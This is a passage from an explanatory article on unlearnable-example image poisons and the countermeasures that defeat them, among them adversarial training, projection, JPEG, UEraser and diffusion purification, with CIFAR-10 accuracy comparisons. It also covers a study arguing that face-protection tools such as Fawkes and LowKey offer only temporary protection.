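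*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports a higher accuracy, 40.28%, for adversarial training on the one-pixel poison. The result appears to depend on the training routine, but it is still less than half of ordinary clean accuracy.

Another poison, EntF, does more harm under adversarial training than under ordinary training. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, a network trained on EntF reached 83.10% accuracy with ordinary training and 73.61% with adversarial training. Someone who uses adversarial training without checking whether it helps can therefore lose accuracy to a poison designed to work against it.

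### Projecting the pattern out of the images

Orthogonal projection makes use of the fact that a linear classifier can often find the planted pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues remove it in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images for 20 passes. Its weights tend to resemble the planted patterns.
2. Subtract from each image the part that lies along the weight directions.
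3. Train the real network on what remains.

Suppose each image has only two values. A clean cat is (2, 1) and a clean ship is (1, 2). The poisoner adds (3, 4) to cats and subtracts it from ships, and the linear classifier finds this direction exactly. Scaled to length 1, the direction is q = (0.6, 0.8). The trainer computes the dot product of q with each image and subtracts that multiple of q from the image.

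```
                  image        dot product with q       after projection

clean cat         (2, 1)               2.0               ( 0.80, −0.60)
poisoned cat      (5, 5)               7.0               ( 0.80, −0.60)

clean ship        (1, 2)               2.2               (−0.32,  0.24)
poisoned ship     (−2, −2)            −2.8               (−0.32,  0.24)
```

After projection, the poisoned images match their clean versions, and the cat still differs from the ship. Projection also removes any information about the object that lay along q. In this example it removes half of the available directions, but for CIFAR-10 it removes at most ten out of 3,072.

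With several classes, the weight directions are not usually perpendicular, so the trainer first replaces them with perpendicular directions that span the same space, written as the columns of a matrix Q. Each image x then becomes x − QQᵀx.

The method works very well on class-wise patterns. It brought accuracy to 89.98% with class-wise error-minimizing noise, almost the same as the 90.16% it gave on unaltered images. With the one-pixel poison, accuracy reached 87.94%. The method requires little extra computation because the trainer fits the linear classifier and projects the images only once.

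It failed on adversarial poison (14.74%) and autoregressive noise (13.03%). A linear classifier cannot recognize the autoregressive rule, so its weights do not contain the pattern. The adversarial perturbations are linearly separable on their own, but the classifier has to learn them from complete images, so its weights probably capture only part of the poison.

Poisoners can also combine patterns. With the one-pixel poison and error-minimizing noise in the same images, projection reached only 39.43% and adversarial training 12.22%.

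### Greyscale and JPEG compression

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) uses ordinary image processing. One of its methods converts the images to greyscale, which removes noise that cancels out across the colour channels. For example, if a pattern adds 8 to a pixel's red value and subtracts 8 from its green value, taking a simple average of the three channels removes it.

Another method, JPEG compression, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. It rounds fine waves most heavily because people notice them least. If the rounding step for a fine wave is 40, planted noise that raises the wave's strength from 0 to 12 is rounded back to 0. A pattern that shifts the brightness of a whole block is much more likely to survive.

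Qin and colleagues tested greyscale conversion and JPEG compression on CIFAR-10. With greyscale, accuracy was 78.05% against error-minimizing noise and 80.78% against the robust version. With JPEG, it was 82.71% against hypercube patches and 84.67% against autoregressive noise. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports a higher greyscale accuracy against error-minimizing noise, 89.09%, but only 20.99% against adversarial poison.

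JPEG compression brought accuracy to between 78.9% and 81.6% on eleven of the twelve earlier poisons in that comparison. These poisons differ greatly, so the similar results suggest that most of the remaining loss comes from the compression itself. If so, heavy JPEG compression lowers accuracy on clean images by well over ten points, more than adversarial training does.

### Augmentation that raises the loss

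Augmentations are random changes to training images, such as cropping and flipping. Stronger ones can alter the planted pattern by far more than 8/255 while leaving the object recognizable. Common augmentations are not enough, however. In Qin and colleagues' tests, MixUp, which blends pairs of images, gave 58.51% accuracy on error-minimizing noise but only 11.40% on autoregressive noise.

UEraser applies three transformations in a row to each training image. One distorts the image's brightness with a fractal pattern, one makes a random ordinary change such as a rotation, and one shuffles the colour channels. In the first phase of training, the trainer makes five random versions of each image, measures the network's loss on each and trains on the version with the highest loss. A version that disrupts the shortcut is likely to have a high loss, so the network keeps training on images in which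 the shortcut does not work. After this phase, the trainer makes only one version of each image, to save time.

UEraser gave 93.38% accuracy on error-minimizing noise, 91.02% on robust error-minimizing noise and 93.16% on autoregressive noise. On clean images, it lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.78% to 93.66%. Choosing the highest-loss version throughout training raised accuracy on error-minimizing noise to 95.24%, slightly above ordinary clean training. The main drawback is training time, since the network needs more than 150 passes through the data instead of about 60.

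Qin and colleagues also tested a poisoner who knows about UEraser and optimizes error-minimizing noise through the same transformations. Models trained with UEraser still reached 90.79% accuracy when the poisoner used all three transformations, and at least 89.07% with every combination tested. The adapted noise also did less harm when trainers took no precautions, with their models reaching 44.26% accuracy instead of 21.21%. This is good evidence that UEraser withstands one adaptive poison, but another kind of noise might do better.

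*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* combines strong augmentation with adversarial noise computed on a two-layer network, which is more than three times faster than computing it on a ResNet-18. The combination gave 88.01% accuracy on error-minimizing noise and 89.00% on NTGA, but only 61.19% on error-maximizing noise, where adversarial training gave 84.75%.

### Purification with a generative model

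A diffusion model learns to turn noisy images into clean-looking ones. To purify a poisoned image, a trainer can add enough random noise to drown out the planted pattern and then use the model to remove both. The trainer needs a suitable diffusion model already trained on other images.

In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, a purification method called ECLIPSE brought accuracy to between 82% and 87% on ten of the twelve earlier poisons, but only to 61.47% on the one-pixel poison and 34.18% on the class-wise blur. A diffusion model removes noise that is spread across the image without a fixed structure, so it may preserve a saturated pixel or a slight blur as part of the picture. The comparison does not include unaltered images, so it does not show how much purification reduces clean accuracy.

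### One poison, several countermeasures

The table gives results from the same paper for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. COIN, a countermeasure designed for convolution-based poisons such as the blur, applies a random transformation to each image.

| Poison | None | Adversarial training | UEraser | Projection | Greyscale | JPEG | ECLIPSE | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.26% | 69.72% | 82.08% | 64.37% | 89.09% | 78.91% | 82.07% | 19.49% |
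| Adversarial poison | 31.41% | 82.81% | 66.46% | 46.35% | 20.99% | 81.32% | 86.33% | 78.24% |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.68% | 83.80% | 45.83% | 29.45% | 38.87% | 81.33% | 87.16% | 33.67% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 25.81% | 59.12% | 43.34% | 30.18% | 66.16% | 80.99% | 82.05% | 32.07% |
| Stable error-minimizing noise | 15.94% | 32.43% | 39.29% | 15.99% | 31.94% | 81.58% | 85.82% | 24.22% |
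| One pixel | 25.32% | 40.28% | 46.55% | 88.98% | 27.33% | 80.87% | 61.47% | 79.09% |
| Class-wise blur | 25.48% | 49.32% | 40.78% | 28.66% | 22.89% | 43.31% | 34.18% | 72.02% |
| Dual-branch poison | 13.26% | 24.96% | 19.55% | 12.81% | 10.18% | 28.88% | 57.49% | 19.21% |

The paper ranks poisons by their average accuracy across these columns. This average understates the accuracy a trainer can reach, because a trainer can try several countermeasures and keep the best model. For instance, stable error-minimizing noise has a low average, but a trainer who tries ECLIPSE gets 85.82%. The best countermeasure for each of the twelve earlier poisons gave between 72.02% and 90.23%. But the trainer needs a small set of clean images to tell which model is best.

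The UEraser results also look too low. UEraser reached 45.83% on autoregressive noise in this comparison, compared with 93.16% in Qin and colleagues' own test. The most likely reason is that this comparison trained for 80 passes, about half of what UEraser needs. Dang and colleagues got 89.36% after 200 passes, using the version of UEraser in APBench, a 2024 benchmark that runs poisons and countermeasures in a common framework. Such benchmarks make comparisons fairer, but a single training schedule can still disadvantage methods that need more training.

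### A poison in both pixels and colour

The dual-branch poison in the last row, published in 2026, combines two patterns that fail under different countermeasures. The first is an adversarial perturbation for each image, within the 8/255 budget, that targets the class three places further down the list. The program computes it by averaging the gradients of five saved copies of the surrogate.

The second pattern adds a constant to the red, green and blue values of every image in a class, with different constants for each class. The program tries many combinations of constants and gradually moves them towards the best ones found so far. Measures of visual similarity limit this colour shift, but the 8/255 budget does not, so part of the poison's advantage may come from making a larger change than most of its rivals.

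When the poison contained only the first pattern, JPEG compression restored accuracy to 80.65% and adversarial training to 77.50%. With only the colour shift, JPEG compression reached 31.93% and adversarial training 28.96%, but greyscale conversion reached 64.44%. With both patterns, none of the three defences exceeded 32%.

Because the colour shift is constant, a trainer can largely cancel it by normalizing each colour channel of each image separately. The researchers combined this with JPEG compression and got 67.97% accuracy, the best result against their dual-branch poison on CIFAR-10. The same combination gave between 79% and 82% on six earlier poisons, so the dual-branch poison is harder to remove but far from immune.

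The dual-branch poison's advantage over earlier poisons was also small in one of the tests on 100 ImageNet classes. With UEraser, models reached 49.22% accuracy after training on the dual-branch poison and between 49.80% and 53.40% after training on the four earlier poisons tested.

*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reports a poison that withstands strong augmentation and adversarial training. It also reports that the poison still works when the trainer adds 20% clean data, which defeats most other poisons.

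### Learning which augmentation to use

Dang and colleagues' countermeasure searches for augmentations automatically. They train a surrogate model on the poisoned images until it relies on the shortcut, then freeze it. A program combines up to 18 transformations and uses gradients to find the combinations that most increase the surrogate's loss. Two penalties keep the transformed image close to the original, so the program does not raise the loss by destroying the object.

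The table compares this gradient search with a random search over the same transformations and with UEraser. All three used the same 200-pass training routine on a ResNet-18.

| Training images | Gradient search | Random search | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.57% | 94.78% | 91.93% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 80.00% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| NTGA, search on error-minimizing noise | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
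| NTGA, search on NTGA | 85.88% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Autoregressive noise | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

The gradient search used a surrogate trained on error-minimizing noise in every row except the fourth. It beat random search when the surrogate had trained on the same poison, but it often did much worse on other poisons. Dang and colleagues suggest that the search specializes in one kind of shortcut. This may not be a serious limitation, because a trainer has the poisoned images and can run the search on them.

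UEraser's three fixed transformations still did better than the gradient search on every poison. The gradient search did better only on unaltered images, where it did not reduce accuracy. The researchers argue that it would also adapt better to a poisoner who designs noise to survive particular transformations, but they did not test this.

### Published images cannot change

The trainer may have the advantage in the long run, even if each new poison defeats every existing countermeasure. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that people have to choose a perturbation before they post a photograph, and cannot change it once the photograph has been scraped. The trainer can store the photograph until a better countermeasure is available.

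Suppose a person posts altered pictures in 2020 and switches to a stronger poison in 2022. If a trainer finds a way around the first poison in 2021, the trainer can learn the person's face from the 2020 pictures and ignore the later ones. To protect the person, the first poison would have to withstand every method anyone might invent while those pictures remain useful.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with two tools for protecting faces, Fawkes and LowKey. Both use adversarial examples to make a recognition system associate a person with features absent from ordinary photographs. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021. The experiments used pictures of 530 celebrities, and in each run one person altered all their online pictures. The recognition system compared features from a pretrained network and gave each new photograph the name attached to the closest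 stored photograph.

Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey failed against a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. Neither model's designers needed to know about the poison, so a trainer could defeat it just by switching to a newer model.

A trainer who does not want to wait can use the protection tool itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on public pictures of half the celebrities and trained a network to recognize each person in both the original and altered versions. The network then recognized other people who had used the same tools. The researchers could also detect altered pictures with near-perfect accuracy.

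They acknowledge that secret randomness for each user might prevent this second approach, because training on one user's perturbations would not help with another's. Designing such a poison was an open problem, and even a working one would not stop a trainer from waiting.

Protection can be worthwhile even if it is temporary. Waiting helps a trainer only if old images remain useful, and some data loses most of its value within months. A company that releases product photographs may only need to keep competitors from training on them for one season. A delay can also be enough if the trainer has plenty of unprotected images and no reason to recover the others.

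This reply is weakest for protecting photographs of faces, the use that first made these tools popular. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. They also warn that a tool can leave people worse off if it leads them to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. They conclude that users should look to legislation restricting face recognition rather than to these tools.
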